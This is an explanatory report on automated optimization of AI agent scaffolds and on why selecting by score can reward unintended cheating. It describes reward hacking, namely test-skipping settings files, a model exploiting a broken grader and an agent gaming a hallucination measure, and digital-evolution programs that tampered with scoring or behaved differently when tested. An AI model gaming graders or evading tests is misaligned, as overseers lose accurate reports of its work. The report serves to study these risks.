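# Outer-loop optimization of AI agents and scaffolds as a source of goal-directed behavior

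## What is a scaffold, and what does an outer loop change?

An AI agent is a language model combined with ordinary software that lets it run commands, search the web, edit files, and keep notes. This software is the scaffold, which many papers call the "harness". Engineers have mostly written scaffolds by hand, reading logs of failed runs and then adjusting a prompt or a tool. Automated systems now do some of this work. A program proposes a change to the scaffold, runs the changed agent on a set of tasks, and keeps the change if the agent scores well enough. This process, called outer-loop optimization, repeats many times and leaves the model inside the scaffold unchanged. It can raise an agent's scores considerably, but it also creates a safety problem because it may keep changes that improve scores in ways nobody wanted.

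### From a model to an agent

A language model is a neural network, a large mathematical function that takes in text and produces more text. Its behavior depends on its weights, the numbers that set how strongly each unit in the network affects the next. Developers set the weights through training, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides into two main stages. In pre-training, the model learns general patterns from billions or trillions of examples. In post-training, developers refine the model, for instance by rewarding outputs that people prefer and penalizing the rest. Much of the behavior that people call "well-behaved", such as refusing to help with a crime or to cheat on a test, comes from post-training. A model is frozen when its weights no longer change.

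On its own, a frozen model only turns text into text, so it cannot open a file or run a program. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how the scaffold of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, lets a model do both. The scaffold first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the working folder and the user's request. The model replies with either a final message or a request to use a tool, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool, the scaffold runs it, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. This cycle repeats until the model replies with a final message. It is called the inner loop, and it consists of one agent working on one task.

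In Codex, every request resends the whole history, so the model's only input is what the scaffold sends. The history keeps growing, but a model can process only a limited amount of text per call, a limit called the context window, so the scaffold eventually has to drop or summarize some of the history.

The scaffold also contains some of the checks on an agent. The Codex prompt describes which folders the agent may write to, whether it has network access, and when it must ask the user before running a command. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* defines an AI agent partly by its working "with little to no human oversight", and how much oversight remains often depends on scaffold settings like these. A program with permission to rewrite the whole scaffold could change them too.

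### One model, two scaffolds

In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of turn-based puzzle games that come without instructions. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for two scaffolds. The Standard scaffold lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter scaffold preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories. Astra's best score was 62.7% with the Standard scaffold and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter scaffold.

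Those two figures come from different reasoning-effort settings, which control how much the model reasons before it answers. With the setting held at "high", the scores were 54.8% and 99.9%, and at "low" they were 17.5% and 98.0%. The better scaffold also cost less, about $19,000 against $41,000 for the "high" runs.

OpenAI had already looked into the cause with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The benchmark's scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also cut off the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the cut-off with summaries, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in this finding, but ARC Prize's runs with Astra point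 the same way.

Gaps that large are unusual among mature scaffolds. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models through three widely used coding scaffolds, then repeated the same combinations unchanged. Their tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. On the 45 hardest, swapping the scaffold changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, the same as rerunning the original scaffold. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports a similar comparison over 642 coding tasks, in which the choice of task explained 32% of the variance in success, the model 2.7% and the scaffold 0.3%.

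Other comparisons find big effects, though each should be discounted somewhat. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested three scaffolds on a benchmark of general-assistant questions and found a 28-point gap for one model, Claude Opus 4.7. That figure excludes runs that hit a software defect. The gap halves to 14 points if those runs count as wrong answers, and one of the three scaffolds also had different tools from the others. In *Meta-Harness*, Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026) list leaderboard scores from 58.0% to 81.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 on TerminalBench-2, a set of 89 command-line tasks. Different teams submitted those entries, and Lee and colleagues could not reproduce the top one from its public code.

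A scaffold seems to matter most when it fails to provide something the model needs. Liu and Han's exceptions fit this. With one model, one scaffold scored 8 to 9 points below the other two, and the deficit was associated with replies that hit a length limit, which that scaffold did not continue. An automated search that starts from a poor scaffold therefore has a lot of room to improve it, while one that starts from a good scaffold may spend much of its effort on score differences that are only noise.

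### The outer loop

The outer loop is the process that changes the agent, scores the changed version, and decides which versions to keep. Stripped of detail, one round looks like this:

```
parent = choose a version from the archive
child  = proposer changes the parent's scaffold
runs   = run the child on the tasks
score  = grade the runs
keep the child in the archive if its score is good enough, else discard it
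```

The archive is the stored collection of earlier versions, and a version's lineage is the chain of ancestors that leads to it. The proposer writes the changes. It is usually a language model or a full coding agent, and it typically works from the logs and scores of past attempts. The score is the number the loop uses to select versions. Actual systems vary every line of the loop. Lee and colleagues, for example, have no rule for choosing a parent. They store every working candidate and make the final choice at the end.

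Lee and colleagues also write the aim as a formula. Let M be the fixed model, H a scaffold, x a task, τ the record of the agent's run on that task, and r the function that grades the run. The search looks for

H* = argmax over H of E[ r(τ, x) ],

the scaffold with the highest expected grade across tasks. M does not vary in this search. Nor does the formula mention what the designers wanted, except in so far as r captures it.

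Training searches over the model's weights rather than its scaffold. Each training step computes a gradient, which measures how the model's error would change if each weight changed slightly. The step then moves all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the error: w ← w − η∇L(w), where L is the error and η is a small step size. People can't tell what the model has learned by reading the resulting weights. An outer loop needs no gradient. It makes a discrete edit to text or code, tests it, and keeps or discards it. People can read the edit, which Lee and colleagues consider an advantage because a scaffold that has memorized answers contains a visible list of them, whereas memorization in the weights is much harder to spot.

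The two processes still have a good deal in common. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) separates methods that update a model's parameters from methods that improve its performance at the time of use, and places self-improving agents closest to the second group. The fit is a little loose, since a scaffold edit persists from task to task much as a weight update does. *HarnessX* (Darwin Agent Team, 2026) maps scaffold editing directly onto reinforcement learning, which trains a system through reward. The current scaffold and its logs are the state, an edit is the action, and the logs and scores are the feedback. If the mapping holds, known failures of reinforcement learning should also appear in scaffold search. The paper lists three, including reward hacking, in which a system collects reward without doing the job.

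### One round with numbers

In a hypothetical example, a bug-fixing agent has two tools, one that reads files and one that edits them. The benchmark has 100 bugs, and a bug counts as solved if a set of tests passes after the agent finishes. The starting agent solves 20.

The proposer reads the logs and finds many runs in which the agent submitted code that crashes immediately. It writes a third tool, which runs the project's tests and returns the output, and adds a sentence to the prompt telling the agent to use the tool before submitting. The changed agent then attempts all 100 bugs. In several runs the model now reads an error message, corrects its patch and tries again. The agent solves 26 bugs, including 18 of the 20 solved before and 8 others. Because the total is higher, the loop keeps the new version, and the next round can build on it. The model's weights are unchanged, and the new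 version differs from the old one only by a few dozen lines of code and one sentence in the prompt.

A gain of six could easily be luck. The outcome changed for ten bugs, eight for the better and two for the worse. If the new tool had no effect and each change was equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur about 11% of the time. Liu and Han cite an experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues in which the scores from ten runs of one unchanged agent differed by as much as 6 points.

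Trying many candidates makes matters worse. Suppose the proposer writes ten useless changes, and every version has an independent one-in-five chance of fixing each of 100 bugs. Each version's expected score is 20, but the best of the ten will score about 26 on average. The effect is smaller in practice, but not zero, because real bugs are less random: an agent solves some every time and others never.

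The usual protection is a held-out score, meaning a score on tasks or tests that the agent under optimization cannot see. Lee and colleagues kept separate test problems for their text-classification and mathematics experiments. For coding, they searched and reported on the same 89 tasks, arguing that a split would leave too few to learn from, and checked for memorized answers by hand and with text searches. *RSIV-Harness* (2026) uses one fixed set of tasks for diagnosis and another for validation in every round, on the reasoning that any change in the validation score must come from the scaffold. This removes differences between task samples, but the same agent can still score differently from one run to the next.

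The proposer's own judgment may contribute little. *Towards Direct Evaluation of Harness Optimizers via Priority Ranking* (2026) examines 150 scaffolds from real optimization runs with three different proposers. Reviewers judged between 44.8% and 48.2% of the updates harmful, though the exact share is uncertain because they assessed the edits rather than measuring drops in score. When the researchers asked the proposers to predict whether an update would help or hurt, average accuracy ranged from 33% to 55%, roughly the same as guessing. The scoring step therefore has to do much of the filtering, and it does so imperfectly. Of the errors outside the prompts, 94.4% remained in the final scaffold.

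### When the score and the task come apart

In a variation on the invented example, the proposer has its new tool write a settings file that skips any test lasting more than a second. When the agent finishes, the grader runs in the same folder, so it reads the file and skips the same tests. Skipped tests don't count as failures, so the score rises to 41. The loop keeps this version over the one without the file, which scored 26. The file was meant to save time, and the model was still trying to fix bugs, but the agent is no better at fixing them than before.

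This is specification gaming, which means raising the score without doing the intended task. Many papers call it reward hacking, whether or not anyone meant to cheat. Two other terms describe more worrying possibilities. Instrumental behavior is behavior that serves almost any aim, such as gaining resources, staying in operation or escaping checks. A system is goal-directed if its aim explains its behavior well and a different aim would redirect that behavior. A chess program is goal-directed because it answers each of its opponent's moves with a new route to checkmate and would play very differently if its aim were to lose.

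An outer loop may be able to produce a badly behaved system around a well-behaved model, because the model bases its choices on what the scaffold shows it, and some of what an agent does never passes through the model. In the example, the settings file raised the score without the model making a bad decision, and a test of the model alone would have found nothing wrong. The effect may be limited, though, because the model chooses most of what an agent does, post-training has shaped those choices, and the loop doesn't change the weights.

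## How do programs search for better prompts, workflows and agents?

Outer loops differ most in how much of the agent they can change. Some change only the wording of prompts, while others write the code that calls the model and handles its answers. A few let the agent edit the program it runs on. A search that can change more of the agent has more ways to improve it, but also more ways to raise its score without improving it, so a loop's safety depends a good deal on which parts it can change.

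### Prompts

GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, rewrites only prompts. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) designed it for systems that call a model several times with a different prompt for each job, such as writing a search query and then summarizing the results. They started from a weakness of reinforcement learning, which often needs tens of thousands of runs because it reduces each run to a single number. A run also produces a lot of text, including the model's reasoning, its tool calls and error messages from the grader, and a language model can read that text and suggest what went wrong.

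GEPA divides the training tasks into a feedback set and a selection set, and scores the starting prompts on every task in the selection set. Each round then has five steps:

1. Pick a version from the pool, and one of its prompts.
2. Run that version on a small batch of feedback tasks, keeping the full record of each run, its score and any written feedback.
3. Show a language model the current prompt and these records, and ask it to work out which instructions caused the successes and failures and to write a better prompt. This is the reflection step.
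4. Run the changed version on the same batch, and discard it if the average score has not risen.
5. Otherwise add it to the pool with a note of its parent, and score it on the whole selection set.

In some rounds, GEPA instead merges prompts from two existing versions. When the run budget is used up, it returns the version with the highest average score on the selection set.

In step 1, GEPA finds the versions with the top score on each selection task. It drops any version that another dominates, meaning that the other does at least as well on every task and better on at least one. The remaining versions form a Pareto frontier, and GEPA picks one at random, with a chance proportional to the number of tasks on which it has the top score. If GEPA always picked the version with the best average, the search would stall as soon as no small edit improved that version.

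Suppose there are four tasks. Version A solves the first three, version B solves only the fourth, and version C solves the first two. A dominates C, so GEPA drops C. A holds the top score on three tasks and B on one, so GEPA picks A three times out of four and B once. B has the lowest average, but GEPA keeps it because it solves a task the others don't.

One of the published examples comes from a question-answering system that searches twice. The starting prompt for the second search was a one-line request for a query. The evolved prompt contains instructions to look for whatever the first search missed, and a warning that merely rephrasing the question won't help. It also contains a sample query about the population of the Madeira archipelago in 2011, which probably came from one of the training questions. Most of the advice would help a person new to the task, but the Madeira query would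 help only with a question very similar to the original.

On six tasks with the small open model Qwen3 8B, GEPA beat GRPO, a standard form of reinforcement learning, by 6% on average while using up to 35 times fewer runs. Its total gain was 13%, against 5.6% for MIPROv2, an earlier prompt optimizer. Agrawal and colleagues point out that the records can expose some of the grader's inner workings. This matters for gaming because the model that writes the prompts can learn how the score works as well as how to do the task.

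### Workflows and agent code

A prompt optimizer can reword an agent's instructions but cannot add a second model call to check the first one's answer. In *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*, Hu, Lu and Clune (2024) searched over code instead, arguing that a program can express any combination of prompts, tools and steps. In their method, Meta Agent Search, the proposer is a language model called the meta agent, which writes one Python function that takes in a task and returns an answer. A framework of under 100 lines supplies basics such as a way to call a model.

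The archive can start with well-known designs, such as chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering. The meta agent reads the archive, describes an idea for a new agent and writes the code, then reviews its work twice to check that the idea is new. The loop runs the new agent on validation tasks, and if the code crashes, the meta agent gets up to five attempts to repair it. The agent then enters the archive with its score, whether high or low. There is no separate rule for choosing a parent, so scores affect the search only through the meta agent, which is instructed to design agents that perform well and are "interestingly new".

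Hu and colleagues tested this on small grid puzzles from the ARC challenge, using 20 puzzles for the search and holding out 60. GPT-4, the meta agent, designed agents that ran on the weaker GPT-3.5. In round 3 of 25, it wrote a design that produces several answers, refines them and combines the best, and later designs kept reusing this pattern. The best agent combined three ideas about feedback that first appeared in rounds 5, 11 and 12, none of which scored well at first. This is the main argument for keeping low-scoring designs in the archive.

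The method also beat hand-written agents by 13.6 points on a reading-comprehension benchmark and by 14.4% on a multilingual math benchmark. These results are from 2024 and used models that did little reasoning unless a scaffold made them. The same designs may add less to a model that checks its own work by default.

The meta agent has more to read as the archive grows, but its own prompts and code stay as the researchers wrote them.

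*AFlow* (2024) searches a narrower space with a more explicit procedure. It treats an agent as a workflow, a set of model calls joined by links that fix their order. It supplies ready-made building blocks, called operators, to limit the number of possible workflows. *A²Flow* (2025), which builds on *AFlow*, lists as examples Ensemble, which combines several answers, Review, which criticizes an answer, and Revise, which rewrites one.

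AFlow searches with a variant of Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from game-playing programs. In a game, each point in the tree is a position, and the program spends more of its time on the moves that have turned out well so far. In AFlow, each point is a complete workflow and each branch is an edit to it. Each round, the program selects an existing workflow, has a language model edit it, runs the result on validation questions, and stores the outcome in the tree. When the search returns to a workflow, the model is given a record of which earlier edits helped and which did harm.

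The selection step should let the search build on good workflows without getting stuck on them. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) reuses AFlow's rule, which combines an equal chance for every candidate with a chance weighted by score. The candidates are the three best workflows so far and the simple one that the search began with, so the search can start over at any round if the best workflows can't be improved.

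This kind of search is cheap compared with training. *Designing Domain-Specific Agents via Hierarchical Task Abstraction Mechanism* (2025) reports that one run with the recommended settings of 20 search rounds and 5 validation rounds cost about $44 and produced a finished workflow as a Python script. *Bilevel Optimization of Agent Skills via Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) extends the approach to skills, which are structured packages that an agent can draw on, and separates the search over a skill's structure from the refinement of its content.

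### Agents that rewrite themselves

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) removed the separate meta agent. The system (DGM) is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are infeasible in practice, so the DGM tests each change on a benchmark instead. The DGM modifies a coding agent, and editing a scaffold is a coding task, so the researchers assumed that a version that gets better at the benchmark also gets better at improving itself.

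The DGM starts from a deliberately simple agent, a frozen Claude 3.5 Sonnet with one tool for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. The DGM then repeats four steps.

**Choosing a parent.** The chance that an agent becomes a parent rises with its score and falls with the number of working children it already has. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, a follow-up to the DGM, print the formula for a very similar rule. Let αᵢ be an agent's score, nᵢ its number of working children, and α_mid the average score of the three best agents in the archive. Each agent gets a weight

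wᵢ = 1 / (1 + exp(−10(αᵢ − α_mid))) × 1 / (1 + nᵢ),

and its chance of selection is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. The first factor compares the agent with the current leaders, and the second shrinks as its children accumulate. For an invented archive of four agents the rule gives:

| Score | Working children | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 14% |
| 46% | 1 | 30% |
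| 42% | 0 | 48% |
| 20% | 0 | 8% |

The best agent is the third most likely to be chosen next, because the search has already tried four changes to it. The weakest agent still has a small chance, and in the DGM no agent's chance ever falls to zero.

**Changing the code.** A model proposes one improvement to the parent agent's general coding ability, using a fixed prompt that contains the agent's code, the log of one attempt at a benchmark task, the patch the agent wrote and the test results. The parent agent then receives the proposal as if it were a bug report about its own program and implements it, which produces a child agent.

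The prompt, which *Hyperagents* reproduces, also includes the benchmark's private tests for that task, which the agent cannot see while solving it. Details of these tests could therefore end up in the next scaffold. To guard against this, the prompt asks for improvements that are not specific to any one issue or repository.

The program tests each child in stages because a full benchmark run for every child would cost too much. Each child first attempts 10 tasks, which check that it can still edit code. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, those that pass attempt another 50. Only a child that solves more than 40% of these 60 tasks and ranks among the two best in the archive goes on to 200 tasks. Scores based on fewer tasks are less reliable. An agent that would solve 40% of all such tasks can easily score 6 percentage points too high or too low on a sample of 60, compared with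 about 3.5 points on a sample of 200.

The DGM adds a child agent to its archive if the child's code runs and it can still edit a codebase, since an agent that can't edit code can't produce children. The child's score matters only later, when the DGM picks parents. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent, from rounds 4 and 56, scored below their parents, and a loop that kept only improvements would have discarded them.

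Zhang and colleagues ran 80 rounds, each producing one new agent. On SWE-bench, the starting agent solved 20.0% of the tasks and the best evolved agent solved 50.0%. On Polyglot, a benchmark of programming exercises in several languages, the starting agent solved 14.2% and the best evolved one 30.7%. The model's weights stayed frozen, so all the gain came from the scaffold. The original edit tool could only handle whole files, while the new one could show selected lines and replace an exact piece of text. In the new workflow, the agent made several attempts at a task and another model call chose the best one. The SWE-bench agent did about as well as the best open-source agent whose results the benchmark's maintainers had confirmed, but worse than the leading commercial agents. One SWE-bench run took about two weeks.

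These results date from 2025 and come from models that are now well behind the frontier. On the 50 Polyglot tasks used in the search, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0%, a gain of 24 points. On the full benchmark, most of which the search had not used, the gain was 16.5 points. The starting agent scored almost the same on both sets, so about a third of the 24-point gain was specific to the tasks used in the search, or was luck. The SWE-bench figure has no such correction because it comes from the subset of tasks used in the search.

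Transfer tests give some evidence that most of the improvement was real. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot without having seen it, nearly as high as the agent evolved on Polyglot itself. The agent evolved on Polyglot improved much less on SWE-bench, scoring 24.5% compared with the starting agent's 20.0%. The scaffold evolved on SWE-bench also worked with other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of the original model, the starting scaffold solved 19.0% of tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5%. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the starting scaffold solved 23.0% and the evolved one 33.0%.

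The researchers also tested the system with one part removed at a time. In the first ablation, the original agent did all the editing, like the fixed meta agent in Meta Agent Search, and later versions never modified code. Scores rose early and then leveled off. The second ablation had no archive, so the system always built on its newest version that could still edit code, and one bad change handicapped every version after it. The full DGM beat both variants on both benchmarks.

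The second result is harder to interpret than the first because that variant also lost selection by score, so each child became the next parent regardless of its score. Testing a variant that kept only the best version so far would have shown how much the archive itself contributes.

Zhang and colleagues ran all the agents in isolated environments with time limits. They report no harmful or malicious behavior, although in a side experiment on hallucination an agent gamed the measure it was meant to improve. They warn that the loop could amplify misaligned behavior from one generation to the next if its benchmark leaves out safety.

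### Making the improver editable

The DGM gets better at improving itself only because its benchmark and its self-editing both involve programming. If the benchmark tested poetry, higher scores would be weak evidence of the agent's ability to rewrite its own code. The DGM also can't edit the prompt that turns logs into proposals. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues try to remove both limits. A hyperagent is a single program containing a task agent, which does the job, and a meta agent, which edits the program. The meta agent's own code is part of that program, so it can edit itself. Earlier systems used similar ideas, including the Self-Taught Optimizer, which updated its improver based on the solutions the improver produced.

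The full system keeps the DGM's archive and its rule for choosing parents, but each parent's own meta agent writes that parent's child, so a better meta agent can produce better meta agents. In the ablation with a fixed improver, the first agent in the archive writes every child. The first meta agent starts with little more than the instruction "Modify any part of the codebase". It also receives the location of the code, the results of earlier versions and the number of rounds left.

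Over the runs, the meta agents added tools that the instruction had not mentioned, including a tracker that logged each generation's score and computed whether performance was rising, and a memory file that later generations read before making changes. In a run on judging research papers, this file made a plan spanning several generations part of the scaffold. In one entry, a meta agent wrote that one version was the most accurate but too harsh, that another was better balanced, and that the next should combine them. A few generations later, a meta agent wrote that a change had gone too far, producing an agent that accepted 94% of papers, and set a target accuracy of 62–64% for the next attempt.

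The figures here are medians of five runs per method. On full Polyglot the score rose from 8.4% to 26.7%, roughly in line with the original DGM, although nothing in the new system was specific to coding. The gains elsewhere were larger. When the task was to predict whether a conference had accepted a paper, accuracy on held-out papers rose from 0% to 71%. A hand-written reviewer agent scored 63%, the unmodified DGM 0%, and a DGM that researchers had adapted by hand to the new tasks 59%, though the difference between 71% and 59% was not statistically significant. Hyperagents also learned to write reward functions for training a simulated four-legged robot. They practiced on making it walk forward and were tested on making it raise its torso as high as possible. The test score rose from 0.060 to 0.372. Most of the evolved agents wrote rewards that made the robot jump, while the adapted DGM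 often wrote rewards that only made it stand tall.

The first agent scored zero on paper review because its answers were in the wrong format, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, and the model inside it may have judged papers reasonably well. Some of the 71 points therefore came from learning the format the grader required. The 8-point gain over the hand-written reviewer is a better guide to how much the agent's judgment improved.

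With a fixed meta agent, the median stayed at zero on paper review and reached 0.213 on the robot task. To test whether the meta agents had become better at improving agents, the researchers froze some that had evolved on the paper review and robot tasks and gave them 50 rounds to build an agent that grades solutions to olympiad math problems. These reached 0.630, while the original meta agent stayed at zero. Transferring the meta agent alone gave 0.620, and transferring the task agent alone gave 0.100.

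The ability to improve agents seems to have carried over to a new subject. But the starting point was again a format failure, and the advantage shrank when the search ran longer. After 200 rounds with self-editing switched on, hyperagents with a transferred start reached 0.640 and those starting from scratch reached 0.610, a difference that was not statistically significant. The transferred skill appears to have sped up early progress more than it raised the final score.

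A hyperagent can change its prompts, tools, memory, control flow and the way it calls the model. It cannot change the model itself, the task data, the evaluator or the number of rounds. It also cannot change the rule for selecting parents, except in one preliminary experiment. Zhang and colleagues set these limits partly to prevent gaming, but they concede that hiding the test tasks does not stop an agent from gaming the training score.

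### A strong proposer with all the records

Meta-Harness focuses on what the proposer can see. The proposer is an off-the-shelf coding agent, Claude Code with Opus 4.6, which does not change during the search. Lee and colleagues save the code, scores and full run logs of every candidate in a folder, which the proposer explores with ordinary file commands. In each round, the proposer chooses which files to read and writes new scaffolds. The loop checks that each scaffold has the right interface, runs it on the search tasks and saves the results. A typical search tries about 60 scaffolds in 20 rounds.

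One evaluation can produce 10 million tokens of logs (a token is a word or part of one), while the earlier optimizers in the comparison worked with at most about 30,000 per step. In the most demanding setting, the proposer read a median of 82 files per round. An ablation on text classification suggests that access to the raw logs matters. The best scaffold reached 41.3% accuracy on the search tasks when the proposer saw only the code and scores of earlier candidates, 38.7% when it also saw written summaries of the runs, and 56.7% when raw logs replaced the summaries. The summaries may have left out the details that explain a failure.

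The same experiment raises doubts about the more elaborate selection rules. As a control, Lee and colleagues generated variants of the starting scaffold independently, without any search, and the best scored 44.2%. The best variants from GEPA and two program-search systems, OpenEvolve and TTT-Discover, scored 40.2%, 43.3% and 45.6%, respectively, so none did clearly better than the control. All three were built for smaller problems, which makes this a hard test for them, and the main evidence for GEPA comes from work on prompts.

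When a task has two aims, such as high accuracy and short prompts, Meta-Harness keeps every scaffold on the Pareto frontier, so a less accurate scaffold is kept if nothing as accurate is shorter. On held-out text-classification tasks, its chosen scaffold scored 48.6%, against 40.9% for the best hand-designed method. On olympiad math, a scaffold that retrieved similar solved problems helped all five models it was tried with, by 4.7 points on average over no retrieval, but by only 1.3 points over ordinary keyword search. On the command-line tasks of TerminalBench-2, its scaffold scored 76.4% with Opus 4.6, against 74.7% for the better of the two scaffolds the search started from. That gap is about one and a half tasks out of 89, measured on the same tasks that guided the search.

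In that last search, the proposer ran something close to a controlled experiment. Two early candidates combined structural fixes with changes to the prompt, and both scored worse than before. The proposer hypothesized that the prompt change they shared was the cause, tested the structural fixes separately, and eventually switched to a safer addition that became the best candidate of the run. A proposer that can isolate causes this way could also use the logs to work out how a grader behaves.

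Other groups have also used the method. *HERO* (2026) reran it as a baseline, with GPT-5 proposing three candidates per round for 4 to 11 rounds, and kept the starting scaffold if no candidate beat it. *AutoDesign* (2026) applies the same kind of search to agents that produce designs, where an evaluator has to judge the quality of the finished design.

### Changing the scaffold and the weights together

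Lee and colleagues suggested that a natural next step would be to evolve the scaffold and the weights together. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) did this with Qwen3 8B in *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving*. In their system, HASE, the model edits the scaffold itself instead of relying on a separate proposer. On each attempt at a task, it can submit a solution immediately or first open and rewrite certain scaffold files. Each edit affects only that attempt. GRPO then adjusts the weights according to the reward for the submitted solutions.

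Editing a file earns nothing in itself. To find edits worth keeping, HASE compares the reward R with the edited scaffold h′ to the reward with the current scaffold h on the same input:

credit = max(0, R(h′) − R(h)).

Edits with positive credit go on a shortlist. Each phase contains one or more passes of training. At the end of the phase, a fixed program tests the shortlisted scaffolds on validation tasks and makes the best one permanent. The shared scaffold changes only between phases, while the weights change throughout.

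In some tasks, HASE can also edit the grader, which no other system described here can do. It uses two graders. The local grader, which can be edited, gives quick feedback during training. The outside grader is reliable and the model cannot access it, but HASE uses it only at the end of a phase. HASE keeps a list of solutions that the two grade differently. It accepts a change to the local grader only if the new version resolves more of these mismatches and still handles the other cases correctly.

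Luo and colleagues tested this by starting with a broken local grader for a task of packing circles into a square. The grader did not check whether circles overlapped or stuck out of the square. The model quickly exploited this, producing solutions that scored 35.46 locally and 0 with the outside grader. It then added the two missing checks, and the two graders' scores matched again at 2.607. Later solutions exploited a second flaw, a tolerance that let circles overlap very slightly. After another repair, the score reached 2.636, matching the result of AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's program-search system. The repairs worked because there was a trustworthy outside grader to match. Even after a repair resolves the known mismatches, the local grader may still misjudge solutions that no one has submitted yet.

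A second geometry problem, placing 11 points in a triangle, gives some idea of what training the weights adds. When the researchers froze the weights, the system still repaired its grader, but the best valid score stopped at 0.0219. When they also trained the weights, it reached 0.0361. Each of these scores apparently comes from a single run. In a text-classification task with a fixed grader, where the model must name a disease from its symptoms, HASE scored 87.0% on average over five seeds. Meta-Harness had scored 86.8% with a far larger model as the classifier.

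Training the model and scaffold together makes the result harder to check. With a frozen model, testers can examine the model once and attribute any later change in behavior to the scaffold. If the weights change too, earlier tests no longer apply to the model in use, and a change in behavior may come from the weights or the scaffold.

### The systems compared

Every one of these systems keeps some grader fixed by design.

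| System | What may change | What stays fixed | Who proposes | What selects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA (2025) | Wording of prompts | Weights, control code, grader | A language model that reads run records | A gain on a small batch admits a version; Pareto sampling picks parents; the best average wins |
| Meta Agent Search (2024) | The agent's code | Weights, meta agent, grader | The fixed meta agent | Every working agent enters the archive; the meta agent reads the scores |
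| AFlow (2024) | Workflow steps, their order and prompts | Weights, search rule, grader | A language model that edits workflows | Tree search that mixes equal and score-weighted chances |
| DGM (2025) | The agent's own code | Weights, proposal prompt, parent and archive rules, benchmark | The parent agent, guided by the fixed prompt | Ability to edit code admits a version; score and number of children pick parents |
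| Hyperagents (2026) | The agent's code, including its meta agent | Weights, evaluator, task data, number of rounds, parent rule | The parent's own meta agent | A working program enters the archive; score and number of children pick parents |
| Meta-Harness (2026) | Scaffold code | Weights, proposer, search tasks, grader | Claude Code, with access to all earlier records | No parent rule; the Pareto frontier at the end |
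| HASE (2026) | Weights, chosen scaffold files and, in some tasks, the local grader | Outside grader, list of editable files, review rules | The model in training | Reward for the weights; validation score for the scaffold; agreement with the outside grader for grader edits |

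## Why can selecting on a score favor cheating that nobody intended?

All of these loops keep some grader out of the agent's reach, but a grader that nobody can edit may still make mistakes. Selection can turn those mistakes into systematic cheating even if the designers, the proposer and the model all aim at an honest result. The argument has three premises:

1. The score differs from the task, so some versions score better than their work deserves.
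2. The loop can reach some changes that exploit the difference.
3. The loop keeps versions with high scores, whatever produced the scores.

If all three hold, versions that exploit the grader will tend to survive and become parents, and their descendants will inherit the exploit, even if nobody intended it. In the invented bug-fixing example, the loop kept the settings file because of its score, whatever the proposer's reason for writing it.

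Any of the premises can fail, however. How likely unintended cheating is depends on the grader's mistakes and on the search.

### Cheating by blind search

Digital evolution, which breeds computer programs and simulated creatures, produced examples of unintended cheating long before language models. A typical system copies candidates with random changes, scores each copy with a fitness function, and breeds from the best. Random changes have no purpose, so any cheating that spreads must be the result of selection.

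*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 anecdotes of surprising results, chosen from 90 submissions by researchers on the field's mailing lists. Because the anecdotes were selected, they can show what is possible but not how often it happens.

In 1994, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures that he hoped would learn to walk. He scored each creature on its average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. Evolution produced tall, rigid creatures that fell over, because falling from a height gave them a high speed. To prevent this, Sims had to let each creature settle before he started measuring.

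GenProg, a system that repairs faulty programs by evolving their code, scores a candidate by the number of tests it passes. Researchers gave it a broken sorting program and tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which passed because an empty list has nothing out of order. In another experiment, the score measured how closely a program's output matched the correct output stored in files. One candidate deleted the files, and the scoring code then gave perfect marks to that candidate and to others that had done nothing. Deleting the files was tampering, which means a change that damages how versions are run, scored, recorded or selected, whatever its author intended.

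Charles Ofria's experiment produced behavior that looks even more like deceit. He wanted to stop self-copying programs from evolving to copy faster. After each mutation, his system measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent. Copying speeds held steady for a while and then rose. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and some programs had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs.

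Ofria changed the test inputs to match the normal environment. Programs then evolved to perform the speed-boosting tasks only some of the time, at random. A program that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and the survivors copied themselves faster afterward. He solved the problem by tracking copying speed along each lineage in the live population and removing any program that copied itself faster than its ancestors had.

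Selection is enough to explain this behavior, even though a person who acted this way would be hiding something from an inspector. The system deleted every program that was fast during the test and left the others to multiply.

One repair fixed some of these problems, but others kept coming back. When William Punch used evolution to search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, the search placed every atom at the same point, which the physicists' energy model allowed. The physicists corrected the model, but the next search broke a different physical law, and they ended the collaboration.

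These cases show that cheating doesn't require intent. They are weaker evidence about today's loops, which usually try far fewer candidates than digital evolution does and use proposers that choose their changes instead of making them at random.

### What a score leaves out

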